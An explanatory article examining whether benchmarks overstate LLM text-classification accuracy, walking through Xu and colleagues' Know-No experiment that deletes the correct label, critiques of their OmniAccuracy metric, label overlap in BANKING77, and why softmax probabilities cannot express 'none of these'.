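# Do benchmarks overstate how well large language models classify?

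## How language models are tested on classification

Text classification means sorting text into categories, such as separating spam from other mail or routing a bank customer's message to the right team. Engineers used to train a separate program for each task. Many now use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of writing to predict text. They list the categories in a prompt and ask which one applies.

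Researchers measure how well LLMs classify text with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts that people have already labeled with the correct category. LLMs score high on many of them. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (Xu et al., 2024) argues that these scores overstate what the models can do, because the usual test always includes the correct category in the list of options. A person given a list without the correct category can notice and object.

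### Labels and accuracy

In one prompt, Xu and colleagues used the customer message "An unauthorized payment is in my app". The message comes from BANKING77, a dataset that Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released with *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. Each of its 13,083 messages to a bank is labelled with one of 77 intents, or things a customer might want. These intents are the label set, the list of categories available for an input. This message's gold label, the label that the dataset counts as correct, is "card payment not recognised".

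People assign the gold labels, and some of the choices are close. Casanueva and colleagues note that some of their intents partly overlap. "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" belongs under "failed top-up", but a message from a customer whose top-up seemed to work before the money disappeared belongs under "reverted top-up". Individual words can also be misleading. A message from a customer who has found a lost card and wants to use it again belongs under "link to existing card", even though it contains the words "lost card".

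Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the chosen label matches the gold label. The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/N for N labels: 50% with two labels, 25% with four and 1.3% with the 77 in BANKING77. A score of 80% is therefore far more impressive on BANKING77 than on a test with two labels. Accuracy also misleads when one label is rare. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of German contract clauses of which only 4.9% are legally void. A program that never flagged a clause would be 95.1% accurate on this set without finding any of the void clauses. For such cases researchers prefer the F1 score, which in this example combines the share of flagged clauses that are void with the share of void clauses that are flagged. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts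 as much as a common one.

*Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally as predicting one label for a text *x* from a closed set of labels *Y* = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ}. A multiple-choice question also fits this definition, with the question as the text and the answer options as the labels. But the label set changes with every question, whereas all messages in BANKING77 share the same 77 possible labels. For example, one question in MCTest, a reading test built on children's stories, is what Tom's family bought him to celebrate, and the options are a cake, a car, new clothes and a baseball. The next question has four other options, so the letter A has no fixed meaning across questions.

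Real systems can fall in between. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) used customer messages that each came with their own list of 4 to 21 possible intents.

The formal definition requires the prediction to come from *Y*, an assumption that Xu and colleagues object to. In a closed-label test, the label set always includes the gold label, and the model must pick from that set. With an open label set, the correct category may be missing.

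### Getting a label from a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a written answer. The BANKING77 prompt of Xu and colleagues describes the task, gives the message, lists the intents and asks for only the name of the correct one. A program then has to find a label in the reply. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, had to make their program look for "very positive" before "positive", because the first phrase contains the second. Some models also add "Answer:" or a bullet point. If the program could not extract a label, Cook and Song marked the reply wrong. This lowers current models' scores very little. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of unusable replies fell from 0.22% for the smallest model tested to 0.01% for the largest.

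A tester with access to the model's probabilities can skip the writing. An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it knows. The tester gives each label a letter, asks for the letter alone, and reads off the probabilities of the letters. Deußer and colleagues then discard all other tokens and rescale what is left so that it sums to one:

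$$P(k) = \frac{p_k}{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.10 to C and 0.05 to D. The remaining 0.05 goes to other tokens, perhaps including the first word of "None of these". Rescaling the four label probabilities to sum to 1 raises A to 0.63 and drops the other tokens, so the prediction is always one of the listed labels. Deußer and colleagues measured how much probability this step discards for two open models. With prompts that told the models to reply with only a code, the median probability on the permitted codes was 0.997 for Qwen3.8-27B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-E4B.

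Letters are convenient, but Cook and Song found that short codes lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average compared with scoring each label's full name, token by token. When they restricted the output to the permitted names, the model still could not answer outside the list.

Several companies now sell models only for classification. A decision model takes a list of options and returns a probability for each, rather than generating text. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, accepts up to 255 options per question and can also give the probability that a statement is true.

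That second ability suggests another method, asking a yes/no question for each label. Is this message about a card payment that the customer does not recognise? Is it about a refund that has not arrived? Each label gets its own probability, so every answer can be "no", or several can be "yes". The method needs 77 questions for one BANKING77 message, and the model does not see the competing labels when it answers each one. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) report that a system that asked about each option separately got 76.2% right on JevBench, a benchmark with 231 public decision questions. Their own method, which shows the same underlying model all the options at once, got 81.4%. They attribute the gap to questions that call for comparison, such as which option is closest in meaning.

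To build a conventional classifier, engineers take a smaller language model such as BERT, add a final layer with 77 outputs, and train it on about 10,000 messages with their gold labels. The classifier learns which messages go with which output without using the names of the intents. It can answer only with one of the 77, and adding a 78th requires retraining. An LLM instead receives the list of labels in each prompt, so anyone can add, reword or delete a label by editing the text. Part of Xu and colleagues' argument is that this flexibility lets users give an LLM a list without knowing whether it includes the right label.

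### Replies that pick no listed label

If a tester deletes "card payment not recognised" from the list and sends the same message again, the model may make a forced choice, which means picking a listed label although none is correct. "Pending card payment" would be a natural mistake. The model may also respond in one of four other ways.

- It may reply that none of the intents fits. This is rejection, and it is a claim about the list.
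- It may reply "I don't know". That leaves open whether one of the listed intents is right.
- It may propose a new label, such as "unknown transaction", which implies that the list is inadequate without stating it.
- It may decline the task, for instance because it treats suspected fraud as a matter for the bank's staff. A refusal of this kind carries no information about the list.

Abstention is the broader term for giving no answer, including rejection, saying "I don't know" and declining the task. A new label doesn't count as abstention because it is an answer, though one from outside the list.

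On the original list, which includes the gold label, all four replies score zero. Rejecting every option is a false rejection, because a correct label was available. Once the gold label is removed, the score depends on the scoring rule. Xu and colleagues tested this case in three versions. In one, they added "none-of-them" to the options, and in another, they instructed the model to return "none-of-them" if nothing fitted. In both versions, only that phrase counted as correct, so "unknown transaction" scored zero, even though a bank clerk might find it the most useful reply. The third version gave no hint, and the researchers read the replies by hand because a reasonable new label could also be right.

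Lettered options can also cause scoring errors. In one MCTest question, the correct answer, Rick, was removed, leaving Bob, James and Stephanie as options A to C. Xu and colleagues saw some replies of the form "C. Rick", which a program that reads only the letter would record as Stephanie.

Models also give replies outside the list in ordinary closed-label tests. In *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) show a model that had to label the film-review snippet "press the delete key" positive or negative. It replied "Neutral", and they marked the reply wrong. The phrase is clearly hostile as a verdict on a film, although it expresses no opinion if read literally. The mark does not show whether the model misjudged the tone or found both labels unsuitable.

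Testers can avoid some of this confusion by making "none" an official label and scoring it separately. Laskar and colleagues did so for their contact-centre messages. When a message had a listed intent, the decision model OpenJev found it 92.2% of the time and Google's Gemini-Decision-1 83.3%. When a message matched no listed intent, OpenJev chose "no intent" 27.1% of the time and Gemini-Decision-1 86.8%. Overall accuracy was 79.9% for OpenJev and 84.0% for Gemini-Decision-1, a four-point gap that doesn't show how differently the two models behave.

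### The scores behind the dispute

The first figure Xu and colleagues cite comes from Sun and colleagues, who reported an average accuracy above 90% on five datasets. Two of the datasets contain film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and the other three contain news items to sort into 4, 8 or 52 topics, depending on the dataset. A GPT-3 model from OpenAI averaged 90.04% with a plain prompt and no worked examples. Prompts that asked the model to reason before answering raised the average to between 90.89% and 91.82%.

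Sun and colleagues began by noting that LLMs still did worse than trained classifiers, one of which, RoBERTa-Large, averaged 95.38% on the same data. They raised the LLM's score to 96.38%, but only by showing it 16 worked examples with each message and combining several runs by vote. A classifier trained on the full dataset had picked the examples, so the higher score is partly a result of conventional training.

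Later results are mixed. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two of the five datasets, SST-2 and AG News. The table compares the Claude results with those for GPT-3 (Sun and colleagues), Jev (Deußer and colleagues) and GPT-5.6 Sol (Wu and colleagues). None of these four models was given worked examples. In the last column, the first two figures are for RoBERTa-Large. The other two are from *DeepOpen* (2026), which reports the best of three training runs on BANKING77 and the result of combining four models on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant.

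| Test | Labels | Chance | No training on the task | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 50% | GPT-3 91.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.8%, Jev 96.4% | 96.0% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 25% | GPT-3 90.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4% | 95.6% |
| BANKING77 (bank messages) | 77 | 1.3% | Jev 79.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 86.0% | 94.1% |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 150 | 0.7% | Jev 92.1% | 98.0% |

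The papers did not all use the same portion of each dataset, so differences of about a point mean little. The CLINC150 figures cover only requests that match one of the 150 intents, although Jev could also choose "out of scope".

On the two easy tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored barely higher than GPT-3 had in 2023. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, but scores on these tests had little room left to rise. Scores on BANKING77 have risen more. GPT-4o scored 69.4% on a sample of it in 2024, and Li and Wagle and Wu and colleagues both found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.0%, which is still eight points below a trained classifier. Jev scored only 58.5% on a dataset of emotions whose gold labels come from hashtags. "Above 90%" is therefore a fair description of how LLMs do on broad sentiment and topic labels, but it is too generous for long lists of similar labels.

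Scores have risen further on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions from dozens of subjects. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the best MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the estimated 89.8% for human experts. The leading models now score so close together that the test no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though it cautions that developers may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing.

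## The Know-No experiment and the claim that scores are overstated

Xu and colleagues accept that leading LLMs often pick the right label when it is on the list. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* is about what people infer from that. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Classification tests for LLMs always include the gold label.
2. Understanding a classification task includes noticing when no label fits.
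3. People notice.
4. LLMs mostly do not notice, and pick a wrong label instead.
5. High scores on these tests therefore overstate LLMs' discriminative ability, meaning their ability to tell correct labels from incorrect ones as a person would.

The first premise is roughly right. It holds for the five film-review and news datasets behind the "above 90%" figure, but CLINC150 also includes requests that match none of its 150 intents.

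No experiment can settle the second premise, because it is about what should count as understanding. Xu and colleagues support it with a practical reason. If a user's list lacks the right label, a model that always picks one will return a false answer without warning. That is a good reason to want models that reject bad lists, but a weaker reason to call existing scores inflated. A conventional classifier with 77 outputs cannot reject a message either, and the paper describes this only as a lack of flexibility. The paper's other reason, that developers have improved text generation at the expense of discriminative ability, needs separate evidence.

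The word "overclaimed" makes the conclusion ambiguous. It could mean that the scores are wrong, so that a model with 98% on MCTest would do worse if someone measured the same skill properly. It could also mean that the scores are accurate for complete lists, but people wrongly expect the same performance on lists that may be incomplete. Xu and colleagues write in the abstract that the "perceived performance" is overstated, which fits the second meaning better.

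The Know-No experiment can support only that complaint, because deleting a label doesn't change how often the model was right when the label was there. One side experiment counts against the idea that the scores are wrong. It replaced one wrong option with "none-of-them" in a sample of 250 questions and left the gold label in place. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 99.60% right on MCTest with this option, compared with 98.67% on the full set without it. Its high score therefore did not depend on having no way to reject all the listed answers.

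### The three datasets

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called Know-No to test whether LLMs detect a missing label. It contains about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets.

For BANKING77 (Bank-77 in the paper), they drew 1,000 messages at random and made sure that all 77 intents appeared. The messages average 12 words. For MCTest, they took 250 stories with four questions each. They chose MCTest because it is easy enough that a reader can answer most of the questions by matching keywords. If a model fails to notice a missing answer there, the text is unlikely to have been too difficult for it.

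The third dataset, EquInfer, was new. It imitates a peer reviewer checking whether an equation makes sense in a paper. Each of its 1,049 questions shows about 1,000 words on each side of a missing equation and offers four options, the original and three fakes.

Xu and colleagues collected the source files of papers from leading conferences on language processing and sampled up to three equations from each, 3,877 in all. GPT-4 then wrote fake right-hand sides for each equation, given the left-hand side and 100 words of text on either side of the equation. The researchers threw out fakes identical to the original and asked GPT-4-Turbo whether the others had significant flaws. If it failed to flag at least one of an equation's three fakes, all three stayed in the dataset. Human checkers then removed 400 of the remaining 1,449 questions, mostly because some fakes might also be correct.

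### Prompts, models and people

When the gold label was on the list, the prompt asked for the correct option or options. After deleting the gold label, Xu and colleagues used the three prompts described earlier, two with a "none-of-them" hint and one without. They gave credit for a correct answer from outside the list only when the prompt had no hint.

The Know-No experiment tested five models. Two were among the best of their time, GPT-4o (which the paper calls GPT-4) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The other three were small models that anyone could download: Meta's Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Each test ran three times, with the options in a different order each time.

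Four people provided the human comparison. Xu and colleagues picked 25 MCTest stories with 100 questions and divided the questions into four groups of 25, one for each prompt. Every participant answered all four groups, so nobody saw the same question both with and without its gold label. Each human score in the table is an average over four people and only 25 questions.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of replies that earned credit. These are results from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five.

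| Dataset and prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCTest**, gold label listed | 98.67 | 98.26 | 94.23 | 39.00 | 87.53 | 100.00 |
| Deleted, "none" as an option | 80.17 | 49.83 | 43.10 | 4.33 | 39.97 | 96.00 |
| Deleted, "none" in the instruction | 80.40 | 62.17 | 3.83 | 15.26 | 30.27 | 97.00 |
| Deleted, no hint | 41.30 | 60.30 | 50.10 | 15.90 | 33.60 | 93.00 |
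| Average after deletion | 67.29 | 57.43 | 32.34 | 11.83 | 34.61 | 95.33 |
| **BANKING77**, gold label listed | 69.40 | 65.75 | 42.53 | 39.03 | 45.10 | – |
| Deleted, "none" as an option | 1.83 | 0.90 | 2.13 | 1.43 | 1.13 | – |
| Deleted, "none" in the instruction | 6.17 | 5.30 | 2.90 | 0.87 | 1.60 | – |
| Deleted, no hint | 1.60 | 2.00 | 8.50 | 2.20 | 9.30 | – |
| Average after deletion | 3.20 | 2.73 | 4.51 | 1.50 | 4.01 | – |
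| **EquInfer**, gold label listed | 44.71 | 55.39 | 30.31 | 20.40 | 29.90 | – |
| Deleted, "none" as an option | 1.91 | 8.67 | 38.90 | 9.06 | 5.79 | – |
| Deleted, "none" in the instruction | 2.86 | 9.06 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.29 | – |
| Deleted, no hint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Average after deletion | 1.59 | 5.91 | 13.19 | 3.08 | 2.03 | – |

(The paper prints GPT-4o's average on BANKING77 as 3, but the three results above it average 3.20.)

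When the correct answer was deleted from MCTest questions, GPT-4o's score fell from near-perfect to 67.29% on average, while the human score fell by less than five points. On BANKING77, every model almost always failed after the deletion, even when the prompt offered "none-of-them". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues tested 28 LLMs on MMLU and reported a similarly large drop of 30–50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer.

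A model might fail to reject a list because it could not have picked the right answer anyway. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) controls for this by separately analysing the questions that the model answered correctly in every run with the full list. Know-No has no such control, but its totals allow a rough check. GPT-4o labelled 69.40% of the BANKING77 messages correctly, and gave an acceptable reply to 3.20% after the gold label was deleted. Even if all of those acceptable replies were to messages it had originally labelled correctly, that leaves 66.20% of all messages, or 95% of the ones it got right, for which it chose the gold label when it was there and failed to reject the list when it was not. The same calculation for MCTest gives at least 32%. So inability to pick the right answer cannot be the main explanation on BANKING77, and it explains almost nothing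 on MCTest, where GPT-4o answered nearly every question correctly with the full list. Kim and Jung's control also made little difference to their results. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 11.6% of all their mathematics questions and on 10.2% of those it had reliably solved.

Either kind of hint roughly doubled GPT-4o's score on MCTest, from 41.30% to about 80%. Claude 3 Opus did about as well without a hint as with the better of the two hints. It beat GPT-4o by 19 points when neither model got a hint but lost by 30 points when "none-of-them" was an option, so which model is better at noticing a missing answer depends on the prompt. Human participants scored 93% without a hint. That figure is imprecise because it is based on only 25 questions, but the gap between it and GPT-4o's 41% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

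### OmniAccuracy

Xu and colleagues propose a new metric, OmniAccuracy, to replace ordinary accuracy. It is the plain average of two numbers:

$$\text{OmniAccuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{with}} + A_{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here *A* with the subscript "with" is the accuracy when the gold label is on the list, and *A* with the subscript "without" is the average over the three prompts from which it is missing. For GPT-4o on MCTest, the second number is (80.17 + 80.40 + 41.30) / 3 = 67.29, and OmniAccuracy is (98.67 + 67.29) / 2 = 82.98. The people scored 97.67. The models' OmniAccuracy on each dataset was as follows:

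| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 82.98 | 77.85 | 63.29 | 25.41 | 61.07 |
| BANKING77 | 36.30 | 34.24 | 23.52 | 20.27 | 24.56 |
| EquInfer | 23.15 | 30.65 | 21.75 | 11.74 | 15.96 |

A program that ignores its input and always replies "none of them" gets 0% when the gold label is listed and 100% when it is missing, so its OmniAccuracy is 50. That is higher than the scores of all five models on BANKING77 and on EquInfer, even though the program cannot sort messages into categories. A program that always finds the gold label when it is listed, but never replies "none of them" when it is missing, would also score 50, so a high degree of skill at sorting into listed categories can earn the same OmniAccuracy as no skill at all.

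The trouble comes from the equal weights, which amount to an assumption that half of all inputs have no correct label. It is better to make the share explicit. Call it *p*. A model's expected accuracy is then

$$S(p) = (1-p)\,A_{\text{with}} + p\,A_{\text{without}}$$

and OmniAccuracy is the special case in which *p* is one half. The program that always says "none" has an expected accuracy of *p*, because it is right exactly when no label fits. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the share above which the program wins:

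$$p^{*} = \frac{A_{\text{with}}}{1 + A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-4o on BANKING77, the break-even share is 0.694 / (1 + 0.694 − 0.032), or about 42%. A bank would do better by rejecting every request only if more than that share were unlisted. The break-even share is 75% on MCTest and 31% on EquInfer.

If a system has a sensible list of categories, the share of messages that fit none of them should rarely be anywhere near 42%. The overall scores that Laskar and colleagues report for their contact-centre messages imply that about 19% matched no listed intent. At that share, GPT-4o's BANKING77 results would give an expected accuracy of 57%, against 19% for the program that always says "none". That is 12 points below GPT-4o's ordinary score of 69%, so the ordinary score would still overstate how well it classifies, by an amount that depends on where the model is used.

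Knowing *p* also helps when a model can trade one kind of error for the other. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) gave the decision model Jev simple arithmetic problems with three candidate answers and a "None" option. Jev got 99% right when the answer was listed but chose "None" for only 7% of the lists without it. They then changed the rule so that Jev chose "None" whenever that option's probability passed a set threshold, even if another option had a higher probability. Jev then got 97% right when the answer was listed and chose "None" for 79% of the lists without it. By the formula above, the new rule is more accurate overall once more than about 3% of the lists lack the correct answer, while the old rule is better if the answer is always listed.

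The formula still counts all errors as equally bad. A bank might much prefer a needless referral to its staff over a wrong automatic reply about a stolen card. A correct rejection would then be worth more to the bank than *p* indicates.

### False rejections

OmniAccuracy has a gap that no choice of *p* can fix, because its two halves come from different prompts. When the gold label was listed, the main experiment's prompt never mentioned "none-of-them", so the experiment could not measure how often a model would wrongly answer "none" when allowed to. The always-"none" program makes this error whenever the gold label is listed, and real models make it too.

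Llama 3 on EquInfer is the clearest case in the paper. With the gold label removed and "none-of-them" among the options, it scored 38.90%, higher than its 30.31% when the right equation was among the options. In a side experiment that offered "none-of-them" alongside the gold label, its accuracy was only 15.30%. Xu and colleagues suspect a bias from its training and think the option itself confused the model. A habit of choosing "none" regardless of the equations would fit both the 38.90% and the 15.30%, so the 38.90% alone is weak evidence that Llama 3 can tell when no equation is right. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus showed no such fall in accuracy, which makes their few correct rejections more believable. The side experiment did not cover BANKING77.

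Models over-reject in other tests too. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), which tests models on Bengali social media posts, reports that GPT and Grok models put far too many posts under "Other" when people had sorted them into categories such as technology and education. For images, *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) finds that implausible options make models answer "none of the above" more often without making them any better at telling when that answer is right.

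*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) offers a simple remedy. It deletes the correct answers from a known share of the questions and lets the model answer "none" to any question, without telling it how often "none" is correct. It then reports two rates. The false-answer rate is the share of questions without a correct answer that the model answers anyway. The false-abstention rate is the share of the other questions to which it answers "none". The program that always answers "none" would have a false-answer rate of 0% and a false-abstention rate of 100%, and because the rates are reported separately, the second would not be hidden in an average. Know-No could have reported both rates if it had used the same prompt for complete and incomplete lists.

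### Labels that overlap

Deleting the gold label makes "none" the right answer only if no other label on the list fits. On BANKING77, that is doubtful for some messages. Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that some intents partially overlap, and Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, found nearly identical requests under different intents. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" has the gold label "card arrival". Another customer asks the same thing about a new card, but the gold label there is "card delivery estimate". If a tester deletes "card arrival" and sends the first message again, "card delivery estimate" is a good answer, but Know-No marks it wrong.

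Ying and Thomas came across the problem when their classifier performed worse than expected. They looked for suspicious labels by comparing each gold label with the predictions of a classifier trained on the other messages, and by searching for messages with nearly the same meaning but different labels. Together, the two methods flagged more than 1,400 of the 10,003 training messages, or 14%. Ying and Thomas did not check the flagged labels by hand, so some may be correct.

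If 14% of the deletions in Know-No left a correct label among the options, the result would hardly change, since GPT-4o failed on 97% of all deletions. But the true share may be higher. The 14% figure estimates how many gold labels are wrong, and a deletion can also leave a correct answer behind when the gold label is right but another label is defensible too. With 77 categories for one bank's customers, there could be many such cases.

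The names of the intents make the problem worse, because the models in Know-No were given nothing else. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examined 34 test sets on which Jev did worse than earlier methods. On 18 of them, the main cause was that the annotators had followed a rule that the label's name did not state. BANKING77 seems to have such rules. The trained classifiers of Casanueva and colleagues reached about 93%, so the labels follow some pattern, but one has to see examples to learn it. The two names alone give an LLM no basis for rejecting "card delivery estimate" as the label for the first message.

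### Equations that had already fooled GPT-4

GPT-4 wrote EquInfer's fake equations, and the researchers kept a set only if GPT-4-Turbo failed to find fault with at least one of them. With the original equation removed, each list therefore still contains at least one equation that a close relative of GPT-4o has judged sound. GPT-4o then accepted one of the fakes nearly every time, largely because of how the researchers built the test. The selection may also explain why GPT-4o trailed Claude 3 Opus by 11 points on EquInfer with the gold label listed, after beating it on the other two datasets.

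Some of the fakes may not be wrong at all. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AAAR-1.0*, a benchmark that reuses the 1,049 questions, describe how five senior PhD students checked them. The students asked whether each equation was grammatical and whether the fakes, once typeset, looked different from the original. An equation can differ from the original and still be correct. The example that Xu and colleagues print comes from a paper on machine translation, where the text before the gap announces "the standard cross-entropy loss", a common measure of a model's prediction errors. In simplified notation, two of the options are

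$$\text{A:}\quad -\sum_i \sum_c y_{ic} \log p_{ic}$$

$$\text{B:}\quad -\sum_i \left[\log P(y_i \mid x_i) + \log P(y_i \mid z_i)\right]$$

The gold label is option B, which adds the errors on the original sentences *x* to those on altered copies *z*. According to the text after the gap, the researchers included *z* to help the model handle noisy input, so a reader who sees both options can work out that B fits better. But option A is the textbook formula for cross-entropy, and when B is removed, A matches the formula the text introduces, so many human reviewers would accept it.

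Lou and colleagues also showed models the equations one at a time, instead of in a list, and asked whether each was correct. Three quarters of the equations were fakes, and a program that called everything correct would get an F1 score of 40. GPT-4o got 40.35 and the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got 47.98. The paper's figures imply that GPT-4o accepted 59% of the real equations and about 44% of the fakes, so it was poor at telling right equations from wrong ones. Its ordinary score on EquInfer, 44.71%, was already low enough to show this without a removal test, so that score did not overstate its ability much.

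### Replies in the wrong form

Several of the lowest figures in the table have little to do with detecting a missing label. Xu and colleagues point out that Gemma got 39% on MCTest with the gold label listed because it repeatedly failed to return an option. Llama 3 scored 50.10% on MCTest without a hint and 3.83% when the instructions said to reply "none-of-them" if nothing fitted. The small models tended to answer the question despite the hint, and a correct answer of their own earned credit only in the version without a hint. Llama 3's lower score therefore does not mean it had become worse at detecting that the answer was missing.

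A model that ignores a plain instruction deserves a zero if the goal is to plug it into a bank's software. But the zero is misleading as evidence about discriminative ability, since a model that writes "Rick" when Rick is not on the list has distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found a related problem in tests on images, where studies reached conflicting conclusions partly because they treated replies outside the list differently.

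Giving credit for new answers can reward memorisation. On BANKING77, models sometimes produced the exact name of the deleted intent, which suggested that they might have seen the dataset in training. To check, Xu and colleagues replaced the underscores in the intent names with hyphens. Four models copied the hyphens, but Llama 3 kept writing underscores, so it had probably memorised the names. Some of its 8.50% without a hint may therefore come from recalling the dataset.

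### The missing human comparison

People took part only in the MCTest experiment. Xu and colleagues explain that the other two datasets were too demanding to test in a reasonable time. That is understandable, since a participant would have to read 76 intents for every bank message, or 2,000 words of a technical paper for every equation. But it leaves a gap in the argument, because the evidence that people notice a missing label comes only from MCTest's children's stories, while the strongest evidence that LLMs do not notice comes from BANKING77 and EquInfer. A person given the first of the two card messages, with "card arrival" deleted from the labels, might well choose "card delivery estimate" too.

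MCTest is also the only one of the three datasets on which the models started with very high scores. The case that scores are overstated therefore rests mostly on this dataset, where it is fairly strong for 2024. GPT-4o matched people almost exactly when the answer was listed. When the answer was missing, GPT-4o fell 16 points short of them with a hint and 52 points short without one. Despite its 98.67% score, it did not handle such questions like a human reader.

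Xu's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing NLP Capabilities* (2025), presents the experiment again a year later, with the same models and the same four participants. It does not address the objections to the metric or the datasets. It calls for models that can better express uncertainty, which is a slightly different goal, because a model that says "none of these" about Bob, James and Stephanie may be quite certain. A more useful earlier chapter describes BinBin, a system that turns each label into a separate yes/no question for a small language model. The test data included a "None" class for inputs that matched no label, and the system could assign that class by answering "no" to every question. The Know-No experiment did not test GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus with separate yes/no questions for each label.

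## Picking the best label and judging a label correct

Choosing the best label from a list takes a relative judgement, while answering yes or no about each label takes an absolute judgement of whether it fits the message. Most people can see which of two strangers is taller without knowing whether either is over 180 cm. Similarly, "pending card payment" can be the closest label on the list to a message about an unauthorised payment and still be wrong.

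Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that anyone who could always tell whether an answer is correct could also pass any multiple-choice test, by checking the options one at a time. But someone who always finds the correct option on lists that contain one may not recognize when a list contains none.

That argument assumes perfect judges, so it does not show how large the difference is in real models. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference in Qwen models of several sizes, on mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The models did much better at picking an option than at judging the options one at a time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a question counted as right only if the model accepted the correct option and rejected all the others.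 A model that got each of ten judgements right 95% of the time, independently, would get only about 60% of questions right (0.95¹⁰).

### Why probabilities over a list cannot express "none"

Many classifiers give each label a score and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_N}}$$

The exponentials make every number positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to one. Suppose three labels score 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the scores are instead −5, −8 and −9, the exponentials are tiny (0.0067, 0.0003 and 0.0001), but so is their sum, and the probabilities are the same.

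The second set of scores is the first with 10 subtracted from each. Adding any constant *c* to every score has no effect, because the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{s_k}}{e^{c} \sum_j e^{s_j}} = P(k)$$

If a high score meant a good fit, the first list would contain one good label and the second would contain three bad ones. Both lists have the same probabilities, so a user cannot tell from the probabilities whether a list contains a good label.

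Training does not give the overall level of the scores a meaning, so a high score does not by itself mean that a label is good. The usual training method raises the probability of the gold label, which depends only on the differences between scores. By this measure, a model that gave 5, 2 and 1 to a list with a good label would be no better than one that gave −5, −8 and −9 to the same list. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) describes this as a missing reference level.

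The derivation covers the conventional classifier with 77 outputs. It also covers an LLM when the tester reads only the probabilities of the permitted letters.

### Thresholds, a "none" class and a fixed zero

The simplest fix is for the program to reject any list whose highest probability or score falls below a threshold. A threshold on probability treats the two lists above alike, because both have a top probability of 0.94. It also cannot distinguish three equally good labels from three equally bad ones, since each label gets one third in both cases. A threshold on score depends on the overall level of the scores, which training does not determine. Either threshold may still work to some extent if lists without a good label tend to produce flatter probabilities or lower scores, but training does not ensure that they do.

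Another option is to add "none" as one more class with its own score. If "none" scores 0 in the example, the first list gives the best label a probability of 0.93 and "none" less than 0.01. The second list gives "none" 0.99. Adding a constant to all four scores would still not change the probabilities, but the difference between a label's score and the score of "none" now has a meaning, because the model learns it from lists on which "none" is the correct answer.

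Marín's decision model, ZeroPoint, fixes the level of "none" instead of learning it separately for each input. The model reads the text together with all the options and gives each option a depth *a* of zero or more, where zero means no fit at all. It then computes a weight for each option and for "none":

$$w_k = e^{a_k/T} - 1, \qquad w_{\text{none}} = e^{b}$$

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. The model learns *T* and *b* once and uses them for every input. "None" therefore has the highest probability unless some option's depth exceeds a fixed value, about 1.17 in the released model.

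Subtracting one keeps irrelevant options from reducing the probability of "none", because an option with a depth of zero then has no weight. Without the subtraction, it would have a weight of one. In the released model, *eᵇ* is about 92, so 77 such options would reduce the probability of "none" to 92 / (92 + 77), or 54%. For one request about an alarm, Marín shows that an ordinary softmax gave three unsuitable options a probability of about 0.33 each, while ZeroPoint gave "none" a probability that rounds to 1.00.

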